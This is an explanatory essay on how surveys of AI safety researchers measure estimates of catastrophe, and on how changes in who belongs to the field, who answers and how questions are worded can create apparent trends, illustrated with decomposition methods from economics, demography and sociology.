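# Changing membership of the AI safety community and trends in its estimates of catastrophe

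## What the surveys measure and who counts as an AI safety researcher

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Surveys of these researchers found a median probability of catastrophe of 10% in August 2020, 20% and 30% on two differently worded questions in May 2021, and 25% in February 2026. These figures alone don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

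Three explanations fit the published numbers. Researchers may have grown more worried, people who were already more worried may have joined the field, or the organisers of the later surveys may have reached a more worried group within a field that had not changed.

### Survey terms

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. A person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is informally called their "p(doom)". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, for example under a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow.

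Credences of this kind are imprecise. One alignment researcher who published a set of estimates in 2023 warned that the answer might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without new evidence. So a difference between one person's credences at two dates doesn't always mean that they changed their mind. Averaging over many people removes most of this day-to-day variation, but all of it remains in any one person's record.

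Surveys usually summarize answers as a mean or a median. Suppose five researchers estimate the probability of catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 10%, and the mean is about 27%. If the highest estimate drops from 90% to 40%, the mean falls to about 17% but the median doesn't change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among authors at AI conferences. Their mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median was 5% in both years.

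The sampling frame is the list of people the organisers invite, and the response rate is the share who answer. The frame for the 2023 conference-author survey was every author at six publication venues whose address could be found. AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that runs the survey, wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. It received responses from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%. Organisers of surveys of safety researchers rarely know so precisely how many people they reached. The organiser of the May 2021 survey could only estimate that about 117 people received it.

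A low response rate causes non-response bias if worried and unworried people ignore the invitation at different rates. AI Impacts explains in its methods *FAQ* that it paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people would not select themselves by their views on risk. Response rates still differed between groups. Women answered at about 66% of the base rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia answered at 84% of the base rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. These two gaps bias the average in opposite directions. Organisers who survey safety researchers cannot hide the topic in this way, because the topic defines the group.

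The AI Impacts survey, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, is a repeated cross-section, in which the organisers draw a fresh sample each time, rather than a panel, in which they go back to the same people. Grace and colleagues are therefore comparing two separate samples, taken six years apart in a fast-growing field, when they write that between 2016 and 2022 "researchers seem to have become somewhat less optimistic", although the wording suggests that the same people changed their minds. Surveying the 2016 respondents again in 2022 and matching their answers would have measured within-person change, but would have missed anyone who had entered the field since.

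Changing the group a survey samples from can by itself create a false trend. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023. To check for this effect, Grace and colleagues compared authors from the four new venues with authors from the two old ones and found that their opinions were similar.

### What the questions ask

The surveys of 2020, 2021 and 2026 put four questions to safety researchers, and no two of the four match.

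| Question | Bad outcome | Deadline | Causes that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Extinction, or permanent and drastic destruction of potential | None | Any in which AI plays a necessary part, including misuse and war |
| May 2021, on research | Overall value of the future drastically less than it could have been | None | Too little technical safety research |
| May 2021, on intentions | The same | None | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended |
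| February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment | 2100 | Any; the question does not mention AI |

The outcome column matters a good deal because someone who expects humanity to survive but squander most of its prospects will give a low number for extinction and a high one for lost potential. The alignment researcher with the shifting estimates put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, 22% on AI systems taking over, and 46% on humanity having irreversibly damaged its future in the same ten-year period. This researcher could honestly answer 20% or 46%, depending on which outcome a survey asked about.

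Respondents also read the same phrase in different ways. In May 2021 one person gave 50% on the question about intentions and added that on a narrow reading the answer was more like 15%. Those two answers are further apart than the lowest and highest medians of the three surveys. In February 2026 one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count disempowerment at all as long as human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future.

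Estimates are lower when the question sets a deadline. Respondents in August 2020 gave a median of 10% with no time limit and 5% for the next fifty years. A deadline also makes the answer depend on when respondents expect powerful AI. A researcher who comes to expect it in 2035 instead of 2110 will give a higher probability of catastrophe before 2100, even if they have not become more pessimistic about what such AI would do.

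The effect of the causes column is harder to predict. The 2020 question covered misuse and war as well as misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The 2021 question on intentions covered only misalignment. A consistent person who understood the bad outcome the same way both times would give the broader question at least as high a number, but the median answer was 10% for the broader question and 30% for the narrower one. This may be partly because a specific cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. The answer format also differed. In 2020 respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, while in 2021 they wrote in their own number.

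Because different people answered each survey, comparing the surveys can't separate these effects from differences between the respondents, but random assignment can. Grace and colleagues gave random subsets of their 2023 respondents different versions of the extinction question. When the question asked about AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The share was 41% when the question added "within the next 100 years", and 51% when it named human inability to control AI as the cause, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. The subsets differed only by chance, so the wording is the most likely explanation for the gaps, which run in the same direction as the puzzle of 2020 and 2021.

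The wording of a question can change survey answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which machines would have a given probability of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half for the probability by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the odds of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the usual question. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from people who have not.

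Critics have objected to how the extinction questions are framed. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspect the influence of effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources, whose backers have funded both AI Impacts and campaigns about existential risk. AI Impacts answers that it has little incentive to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. It concedes that it cannot tell how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction and how much on other very bad outcomes.

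These objections apply more to the level of an estimate than to its trend. If a question inflates answers by the same amount every time, the difference between years is unaffected. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016 for this reason, whereas the surveys of safety researchers have had different organisers and wording each time.

### Who belongs to the community

There is no register of AI safety researchers. Survey organisers have defined the group in four main ways, and each definition includes a different set of people.

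The 2020 and 2021 surveys selected people mostly by whether they worked at listed organisations. Only four organisations were on both lists: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy. The 2021 list also included the companies OpenAI and DeepMind, while the 2020 list included more policy and risk institutes and some independent researchers. A list of employers misses academics who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments and, unless someone updates it, staff at any organisation founded later.

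Other organisers let respondents describe themselves. One survey recruited about 125 alignment researchers through posts on two internet forums, offering a $40 donation to charity for each eligible response. One respondent admitted taking part partly for the donation and being unsure whether they deserved the title "alignment researcher". Self-description lets in people at the margin, and recruiting through forums leaves out people who don't read them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) sorted 111 AI experts by professional role, including "AI safety researcher", but accepted only people with graduate coursework or a year's professional experience in machine learning. That requirement excludes many of the philosophers, forecasters and policy researchers whom the 2020 organisers wanted to reach.

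A survey in February 2026 defined the group by invitation to an event, with 59 respondents who were attending a summit for leaders in existential risk. The organisers noted that such a sample probably leans towards people who already think the risk deserves attention. One critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. Others said the sample might underweight some groups, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

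Employer lists and guest lists both reflect personal networks, so an organiser who asks insiders for names will tend to get other insiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who describe the field as a close-knit community with roots in effective altruism, a shared jargon and some risk of intellectual monoculture.

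Counting everyone who has written a safety paper gives a much larger and less clearly defined group. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, found no accepted standard for what counts as safety research, so it defined the field as research focused on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness, explainability and bias, but excludes research agendas, polls of researchers and most work on public policy. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, excluding research published only in Chinese or kept private.

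Most of the people who wrote those articles have little connection to the organisations on the survey lists. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, the three largest producers are Carnegie Mellon University with 646 articles, Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. None of them was on the 2020 or 2021 list. A stricter count, which excluded fairness and general reliability, came to about 2,300 safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. Only about 600 of those had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Identifying researchers by authorship also misses some of the field, since much safety work appears as blog posts or company reports. Nine of the conference papers were about AI control, which is research on constraining systems that may be working against their users.

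The label "safety" divides researchers who work on related problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors at AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. It classed 9,634 authors as purely safety, 7,264 as purely ethics (fairness, accountability and present-day harms) and 3,792 as mixed. Among authors with two or more papers, 83% of co-authorship links joined people of the same class. This suggests two communities, but 51% of these repeat authors were mixed, so the division between safety and ethics depends heavily on the choice of keywords. ETO's definition covers much of the ethics group, but few ethics researchers would attend a summit on existential risk.

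The meaning of "AI safety researcher" also changes over time. The news site Semafor reported that "AI safety" had widened from existential risk to matters such as bias and labour, which annoyed some people in the field while others approved. If organisers invite "AI safety researchers" before and after such a shift, the later sample may include people who would not have called themselves that earlier, and this alone can change the average estimate.

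### Why the cause of a trend matters

Safety researchers' average estimate of catastrophe can rise because people already in the field raised their estimates, because newcomers joined after something persuaded them, or because a survey reached more members of a pessimistic institute. People often read a rise as a sign that events or arguments have persuaded the best-informed observers, but only the first two causes support that reading. The third provides no new information about AI. The average can also fall without anyone being reassured, for example if companies hire many engineers who like the technical problems and never thought catastrophe likely.

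Newcomers can change the field's average estimate even if no existing member changes their mind, and it is difficult to tell whether that change reflects a response to evidence. Suppose a physicist gave AI catastrophe a 2% chance in 2019, moved to 30% after watching language models improve, and took a job in safety. A 2026 survey of the field would count this person as a new member, not as someone who had changed their mind. A student who already believed 30% in 2019 and later finished a degree and found a post would have the same effect on the average, but only the physicist's arrival would reflect a response to events. To tell the two apart, a survey organiser has to know what entrants believed before they joined and why their estimates changed.

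A single well-run survey can provide useful information about the level of concern. AI Impacts defends its survey partly on the ground that many people assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, an assumption that one such survey is enough to test. It is harder to establish whether concern is rising or falling, because the results depend on who responded at each date.

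## How an average can move when nobody changes their mind

The average estimate can differ between two surveys of AI safety researchers because researchers changed their minds or because people joined and left the field. For a study of whether researchers changed their minds, this turnover is a confound, a second influence that changes alongside the one being studied and is easily confused with it. Simple arithmetic can separate the two effects if someone has recorded the right averages and headcounts.

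### Stayers, entrants and leavers

Everyone in the field at either of two dates belongs to one of three groups. Stayers are in the field at both dates, entrants only at the later date, and leavers only at the earlier one. Let S₀ and S₁ be the stayers' mean credence at the earlier and later dates, E₁ the entrants' mean at the later date, and L₀ the leavers' mean at the earlier date. Let *e* be the entrants' share of the later field and *l* the leavers' share of the earlier field.

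The earlier field consists of stayers and leavers, so its mean is S₀ + *l*(L₀ − S₀). The later field consists of stayers and entrants, so its mean is S₁ + *e*(E₁ − S₁). Subtracting one from the other gives:

change in the mean = (S₁ − S₀) + *e*(E₁ − S₁) − *l*(L₀ − S₀)

S₁ − S₀ is the average within-person change among stayers, and the remaining terms are the composition effect. Entrants raise the mean if their credences are higher than the stayers' at the later date. Departures raise it if the leavers' credences were lower than the stayers' at the earlier date, which is why the leavers' term has a minus sign.

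Suppose a hypothetical field grows from 400 people to 1,100 while 60 of the original members leave. The later field has 340 stayers and 760 entrants, so entrants are 69% of its members, and leavers are 15% of the earlier field. The table gives two sets of opinions these people might hold.

| Group | People | Case A, earlier | Case A, later | Case B, earlier | Case B, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
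| Stayers | 340 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Leavers | 60 | 10% | – | 20% | – |
| Entrants | 760 | – | 30% | – | 16% |
| Whole field | 400, then 1,100 | 18.5% | 26.9% | 20% | 20.3% |

In case A, every stayer gives the same answer at both dates, but the field's mean rises by 8.4 points. Entrants add 0.69 × (30 − 20) = 6.9 points, and the departure of 60 relatively unworried people adds the other 1.5.

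In case B the stayers become much more worried, raising their average by 10 points, but the overall mean hardly moves. The entrants lower it by 0.69 × (30 − 16), or 9.7 points, and the leavers make no difference because they agreed with the stayers. Someone who saw only the two overall means would conclude that opinion was stable.

The stayers' average can also hide changes in individual stayers' estimates. If ten people go from 10% to 30% and ten others go from 30% to 10%, all twenty have changed their minds, but S₁ − S₀ is zero.

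Economists use the same formula to study productivity, with firms that open and close in place of people who join and leave. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) compares entrants with stayers at the later date and leavers with stayers at the earlier date. Older methods compared both groups with a single benchmark, such as the industry-wide average at the earlier date.

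The choice of benchmark can greatly change how much of a shift is attributed to entrants. Suppose that everyone in the earlier field puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the stayers then move to 30%, and the entrants also say 30%. Adding people who agree with the stayers doesn't change the mean, so the formula attributes all 10 points to the stayers. If the benchmark were the earlier mean of 20%, entrants who make up 69% of the field would account for 6.9 of the 10 points. Melitz and Polanec found that the older methods mismeasured the effect of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points in data on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, when productivity grew by 40% to 50%.

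Comparing entrants with stayers also has a drawback, because a large negative effect for entrants doesn't necessarily mean that they are unusually relaxed about AI. In case B, the entrants' estimate is only 4 points below the stayers' initial estimate, but the formula gives an entrant effect of −9.7 points, mostly because the stayers' estimate rose.

### When every subgroup moves against the total

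The field's average estimate can fall even when the average rises in every group within it. For example, technical researchers might go from a mean estimate of 40% to 43%, and governance researchers, who work on policy and institutions, from 10% to 13%. If governance grows from 25% to 45% of the field over the same period, the overall mean falls from 32.5% to 29.5%, because the less worried group now makes up a larger share. Statisticians often call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

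In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for splitting a difference between two averages into two parts. One part multiplies each group's change in opinion by the average of its shares before and after. The other multiplies each group's change in share by the average of its opinions before and after. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out her formula and its relation to later methods in economics.

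In the example, both groups' estimates rose by 3 points, so the opinion part is +3. The technical group's share fell by 20 points, and multiplying that by its average estimate of 41.5% (midway between 40% and 43%) gives −8.3 points. The governance group's share rose by 20 points, and multiplying that by its average estimate of 11.5% gives +2.3 points. The composition part is therefore −6, and the two parts add up to the observed fall of 3 points.

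Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the size and average of each group, not the individual answers. Anyone can therefore apply it to a published survey that breaks its results down by type of work, even if the organisers keep the raw data private.

The averages in both subgroups can rise without anyone changing their mind. New technical staff may be more worried than earlier ones. People can also switch between groups. If the technical average is 40% and the governance average is 10%, a researcher with a credence of 25% who moves from technical work to governance raises both averages, because 25% is below the first and above the second. Each subgroup also has its own stayers, entrants and leavers, so the formula for the whole field applies within it.

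### Who was reached and what was asked

The calculations so far describe the whole field, but a survey organiser sees only the people who answer. Let R be the gap between the respondents' mean and the mean the whole field would give to the same question. Let W be the amount by which the question's wording raises or lowers answers compared with some standard wording. Then:

change in the survey average = change in the field's mean + (R₁ − R₀) + (W₁ − W₀)

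Response bias creates a false trend only if it changes between surveys. Suppose half of a field's members put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and half at 10%, and nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind. The true mean is 20%, but if the more worried half is twice as likely to answer a survey, the result is 23.3%. Two surveys with that same bias would both be 3.3 points too high and would correctly show no trend. If the two halves responded equally to one survey and unequally to the other, the results would show a false trend.

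Election polls are good evidence that this happens. In mid-September 2012, a Pew Research Center poll had Barack Obama ahead of Mitt Romney by 51% to 42%. In early October, after a debate in which commentators thought Obama had done badly, Pew had them tied at 46%. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, reports that the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 had also fallen, from 47% to 42%, while the share who recalled voting for the Republican, John McCain, had risen from 32% to 37%. Either the debate had altered people's memories of 2008 or the October poll had reached more Republicans.

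Pew had questioned different people each time, so its polls could not show whether individuals had changed their minds. Gelman and colleagues used a panel of Xbox users, 83,283 of whom had answered at least once before the debate. Panel members had given their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they registered. For two weeks after the debate, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to take part. Once the researchers adjusted for this, most of the swing to Romney disappeared.

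YouGov's *Beware the phantom swings*, published during the 2016 presidential campaign, explained why ordinary polls can't settle whether voters have changed their minds. If 5% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the lead changes by 10 points, but a different mix of respondents can produce the same change when nobody switches. Surveys of safety researchers have the same weakness and far fewer respondents. An alarming AI incident could make worried researchers more likely to respond and raise the average estimate of catastrophe, while a busy month at a pessimistic institute could keep its staff from responding and lower it.

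The wording gap W is easier to deal with. Repeating the same question keeps W₁ − W₀ close to zero, and organisers who change the wording can measure the effect by randomly assigning respondents to different versions, as Grace and colleagues did.

### How little the overall mean reveals

Organisers often publish an overall average without separating new members from old ones. Readers can then calculate only a range for what the members who stayed might believe, and that range can be very wide.

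If a field grows from 400 people to 1,100, at least 700 of the later members, or 64%, must be entrants. Suppose nobody has left, the later mean is 30%, and nobody knows what the entrants think. If all the entrants estimate 0%, the stayers, who are 36% of the field, must average 30 ÷ 0.36, or 83%. If the entrants average 47%, they account for the whole 30%, and the stayers must all estimate 0%. So the stayers' mean can lie anywhere from 0% to 83%.

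Less extreme assumptions still allow a wide range of results. If the entrants' mean is between 20% and 40%, the stayers' mean is between 12% and 48%, which could be either a large fall or a large rise from an earlier mean of 20%. The range is much narrower when the field grows slowly. If entrants were only 10% of the later group, the stayers' mean would have to be between 22% and 33%, whatever the entrants believed.

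An organiser can remove most of the uncertainty by asking respondents what year they started working in the field. The organiser can then average stayers' and entrants' estimates separately and get S₁, E₁ and *e* from the later survey alone.

The stayers' earlier mean, S₀, is harder to get because nobody knows at the time who will leave, but leavers are usually a smaller group. If 15% of the earlier field later left and the earlier mean was 20%, S₀ must be between 6% and 24%. All these limits assume that the respondents represent the field. If they don't, the true uncertainty is larger.

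### Why medians don't split this way

The formula works because a field's mean is the weighted average of its groups' means. Medians don't have this property, so the formula doesn't apply to the best-known results from surveys of safety researchers, which are medians.

Three stayers who answer 10%, 20% and 30% have a median of 20%, and three entrants who answer 20%, 40% and 60% have a median of 40%. The median of all six is 25%. If the lowest entrant had answered 35% instead of 20%, both groups would still have the same medians, but the overall median would be 32.5%. The groups' sizes and medians therefore don't determine the overall median, so no formula can split a change in it using those figures alone.

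A stable median can also hide changes of mind within a fixed group. For example, three people might put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and 60%. Later, the first two raise their estimates to 20% and 30%, and the third lowers theirs to 10%. The group's median is 20% at both dates, even though the median change is a rise of 10 points.

Organisers who avoid the mean because a few very high answers can move it could instead report the share of respondents who give at least 10%, or some other threshold. This share is the mean of a yes-or-no answer, so a change in it can be split exactly into a part due to changing membership and a part due to changing answers. Kitagawa designed her method for rates of this kind. But the share misses any movement that doesn't cross the threshold, such as a rise from 15% to 60%.

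### Reweighting

Reweighting means recalculating a survey's average as if its subgroups had the same shares as in another sample. In the example of technical and governance researchers, applying the earlier shares to the later survey gives a mean of 0.75 × 43 + 0.25 × 13, or 35.5%. That is 3 points above the earlier mean of 32.5%, so reweighting reveals the rise that the growing share of governance researchers had hidden. An organiser with access to the individual answers can reweight a median in the same way.

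Demographers call this direct standardisation, and it is much older than Kitagawa's formula. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace it to the actuary Neison, who apparently worked it out over Christmas 1843. Neison was responding to a proposal by the reformer Edwin Chadwick to compare the health of districts by their average age at death. A district with many children and few old people would do badly even if it were healthy. Neison instead calculated what each district's figure would have been with the same age distribution as the metropolis.

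The result depends on which subgroups the analyst picks. Keiding and Clayton describe an example from the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, who studied 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. The expected number was 301 at the age-specific death rates of all Danish men, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number was 392, and doctors looked healthier than their neighbours. Westergaard advised analysts to keep dividing the data until further division no longer changed the result.

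The estimated effect of changing opinions can also depend on whether the analyst uses the earlier or later membership shares as the standard. Suppose that, in the example above, technical researchers instead rise from 40% to 50% and governance researchers stay at 10%. The rise due to changing opinions is 7.5 points with the earlier shares but 5.5 with the later ones, because technical researchers' share has fallen. Kitagawa's method averages the two and gives 6.5. All three figures are valid, but an analyst who reports only one should name the standard, and it is safer to publish the subgroup averages as well.

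Reweighting removes a bias only if the people in each subgroup who answered resemble those who didn't. When Gelman and colleagues weighted the Xbox panel by age, sex, race, education and state, which are similar to the variables most pollsters use, the false swing to Romney remained. It disappeared only when they added party, ideology and past vote. Age and country may be similarly weak at correcting bias in surveys of safety researchers. Type of work, employer and year of entry are better candidates, and respondents' earlier estimates of the risk would be better still.

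Small samples limit how many of these variables an organiser can use. Dividing people by three kinds of work, three kinds of employer and three periods of entry creates 27 subgroups. A survey with 59 respondents, like the one at the February 2026 summit, would average about two people per subgroup, and some would probably be empty. Gelman and colleagues handled sparse subgroups with a statistical model that estimates each one partly from data on similar subgroups, but they had thousands of responses a day.

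Weighting can also hide a real change. If a researcher becomes more worried and therefore leaves an AI company to campaign for a pause in development, the change of mind caused the change of employer. Holding the mix of employers constant would then treat part of a real rise in concern as a composition effect. Gelman and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by using the party that panel members gave when they registered rather than the one they named after the debate.

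The statistician Edward Simpson illustrated this danger in 1951 with a pack of cards that a baby had played with. The baby liked red cards and court cards, so those were dirtier. In the full pack, colour is unrelated to whether a card is a court card, but sorting the cards by cleanliness creates a link between the two. As Keiding and Clayton explain, Simpson applied the same numbers to a medical treatment, with patients' sex in place of cleanliness, and in that case looking at each sex separately gave the right answer. Whether to divide the data therefore depends on what causes what, which an analyst can't work out from the numbers alone.

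### Turnover in public opinion

Sociologists have the same problem with whole populations, which gain young adults and lose old people every year. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from*, noted that many discussions assume public opinion changes because people's opinions do, and overlook the possibility that it changes "because publics change". Firebaugh used repeated cross-sectional surveys to separate these two sources of change.

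Such methods can work because a person's year of birth never changes, so each new sample includes people born in the same years as those in the last. If the average answer of people born in the 1930s moves between two surveys, they have probably changed their minds. If each generation's average stays the same while the national average moves, the cause is younger generations replacing older ones. Firebaugh studied American attitudes to gender roles from 1972 to 1988 and found that individual change and generational turnover both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views. Turnover contributed at a steady rate, while the contribution from individual change was erratic from survey to survey.

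Generational replacement explains more of the change in opinion on some topics and in some periods than in others. *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories* compared Americans' tolerance of communists and atheists in 1954 and in 1972–73. Tolerant answers rose by about 23 points on average. Davis attributed about 4 of these points to the better education of younger generations and about 5 to generational replacement apart from education, so replacement accounted for well under half of the rise.

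Surveys of safety researchers could group people by the year they entered the field instead of the year they were born and follow, for example, everyone who joined in 2019. This would be less reliable than following a generation. People leave a generation mainly by dying, which usually has little to do with their opinions, but safety researchers may leave the field because they have stopped believing in the danger or have given up hope of preventing it. Either kind of departure would shift the 2019 group's average even if nobody who stayed changed their mind.

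A panel avoids this difficulty, but it also picks up changes that don't last. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) contrasts two models of how people answer the same question over the years. In the active updating model, new experiences shift a person's view, and the next answer starts from there. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and their answers move away from it only temporarily.

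Distinguishing between these models takes at least three answers from the same person. Someone who answers 10%, then 30%, then 30% again seems to have changed their mind, whereas a third answer of 10% suggests that the change was temporary. Kiley and Vaisey applied this idea to 183 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, using panels from 2006 to 2014. They found that most of the apparent change was short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, in public behaviour, and in beliefs about high-profile issues.

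Averaging over a large group cancels out random changes in individuals' estimates, but not a shared reaction to the news. Under the settled dispositions model, a whole population's estimates can shift together for a while and then return. A survey of safety researchers taken just after a striking AI release could therefore record a real rise in individual researchers' estimates that is gone a year later.

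Other sociologists think adults change more than this. According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), findings of stability come from short panels, while growing evidence from longer ones shows lasting change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to a habit of asking whether people change at all, rather than the more useful question of how much. It is also unclear how well results about churchgoing or party loyalty apply to estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The evidence about AI has changed a great deal in a few years, so researchers have more reason to update their estimates than people have to change their answers to most survey questions.

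### Philosophers in 2009 and 2020

At least one survey of an academic field has distinguished between people changing their minds and changes in who belongs to the field. PhilPapers, an online database of philosophy, surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. The organisers reused the original 30 questions and compared the results of the two rounds in three ways: between the 99 departments surveyed in 2009 and 100 similar ones in 2020, within the 2009 departments, and among people who took part both times.

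The comparison had to be limited to similar departments because the 2020 survey went to a much broader group of philosophers. In 2009, 14.6% of respondents accepted or leaned towards theism. In 2020, the figure was about 19% in the full sample but only 12.5% among comparable departments, so the apparent rise came from surveying a broader group.

PhilPapers tracks changes of opinion with a measure called swing. For a question with two answers, swing is half the change in one answer's lead over the other. The swings for departments sometimes differed from those for individuals.

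| Position | Swing in comparable departments | Swing among the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Some knowledge is independent of experience | +4.3 | −1.5 |
| Moral judgements do not by themselves motivate | +4.4 | 0 |
| Logic: non-classical | +6.7 | +4.8 |
| Trolley problem: do not divert the trolley | +3.1 | +5.9 |

People who answered twice moved slightly in the opposite direction from their departments on the question of knowledge independent of experience. The view that moral judgements don't by themselves motivate people overtook its rival in the departments but made no net gain among individuals. Individuals shifted more than their departments did on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

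The organisers also recalculated the departments' swings without the people who had answered both times. Positions that did better in the departments than among those people were often more popular with younger philosophers. The organisers concluded that much, but not all, of the difference came from younger staff who had not taken the 2009 survey. Most swings among the people who answered both times were below 2 points over eleven years.

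The philosophers who answered twice did not perfectly represent the stayers. In 2009 they were evenly divided on moral motivation, with 34.7% on each side, while respondents in the surveyed departments as a whole favoured, by 34.9% to 29.8%, the view that moral judgements motivate. Philosophers willing to take a long survey twice may also differ from their colleagues in how readily they change their minds.

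## Why people who join may hold different views from those already there

New members change a field's average estimate only if their estimates differ from those of the people already there. Many people go into AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous. Others grow more worried after they join, as they study the risk and talk to colleagues. A survey taken at a single date can't easily distinguish the two groups.

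### Hearing out the arguments

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell, which describes how a group can come to consist almost entirely of believers whether or not its beliefs are true. People meet an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and listen to a first round of arguments. Each person perceives the arguments' true strength plus a random error, which averages zero across people. Those who find the arguments too weak stop listening. The others put their remaining objections to an advocate, who replies with a second round of arguments, and the process repeats.

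Suppose 1,000 people hear the first round and half the listeners drop out after each round. About 62 remain after four rounds, and nearly all of them believe the claim because the people who doubted it have left. If all 1,000 had stayed for every round, most would still have been unconvinced.

The random errors no longer cancel out among those who stay. Suppose the first argument deserves 5 out of 10, and each listener is equally likely to rate it 2 points too high or 2 points too low. People stay if they rate it at least 6, so half rate it 7 and stay, and half rate it 3 and leave. The average error among all listeners is zero, but everyone who stays has overrated the argument by 2 points.

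The number of people who remain after hearing a series of arguments is some evidence of how persuasive the arguments are, provided the starting number is known. If 1,000 people hear four arguments in turn, and 60% of listeners are persuaded each time and stay for the next, about 130 remain at the end. If only 40% are persuaded each time, about 26 remain. Someone who meets only the people who remain finds general agreement in both cases. Surveys of safety researchers have this limitation because nobody keeps a list of people who read one essay about AI risk, thought it weak and didn't join the field.

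Trammell also considers a long argument in which each step seems plausible. If there are ten steps and 80% of people independently accept each one, only about 11% accept them all. The rest reject the argument at different steps, so believers can correctly say that most people disagree with any given sceptic's objection, even though about nine in ten reject the argument as a whole.

People probably differ in how receptive they are to this kind of argument. Suppose half of the 1,000 find each round convincing 80% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time. The first round convinces half of those who hear it and the fourth convinces 79%, even though the fourth is no better than the first. About 206 people remain at the end, and all but about one of them are from the receptive half.

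With people like these, how they enter the field affects who joins. If employers hire people who have heard only the first round, a fifth of the candidates come from the unreceptive half. After four rounds, almost none do. A field that once recruited devoted readers of long online essays and now recruits through job advertisements would therefore take on more people who doubt the later arguments. If the filter stayed the same, recruitment would not cause this change, because new members would have passed the same test as existing ones.

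Readers of the post suggested variations. Charlie Steiner thought people might sample all the arguments at different rates and then lose patience with the whole subject, which would make little difference to the result. Another reader, 1a3orn, said that a movement with bad opening arguments will face fewer objections later, because critics leave early. 1a3orn compared this to scam emails so implausible that only credulous people reply, but thought belief systems could develop this way without anyone intending it.

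### Replies to the filter argument

Poor rebuttals from critics may be evidence that a claim is true. Raemon, who commented on the post, at first held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk, because a clever advocate can make a complicated argument convincing even if it is false. Over four years, Raemon read replies from critics, thought they missed the main points, and became more confident that the risk was real. Noosphere89 agreed that bad rebuttals are some evidence, but thought that strong selection limits how much anyone can learn from them.

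Trammell's filter supports that caution. A critic who stopped after the first round has not heard the later arguments and has little reason to spend years on a better reply. False claims will therefore often attract poor rebuttals too. Suppose a true claim draws mostly poor rebuttals 95% of the time and a false one 80% of the time. Someone who gave the claim a 20% chance should, after finding the rebuttals poor, raise that only to about 23%. Rebuttals from critics who have studied the subject as long as its advocates are better evidence. Raemon has since found some such critics who address most of the real points, but does not think their arguments add up to a case that the risk is small.

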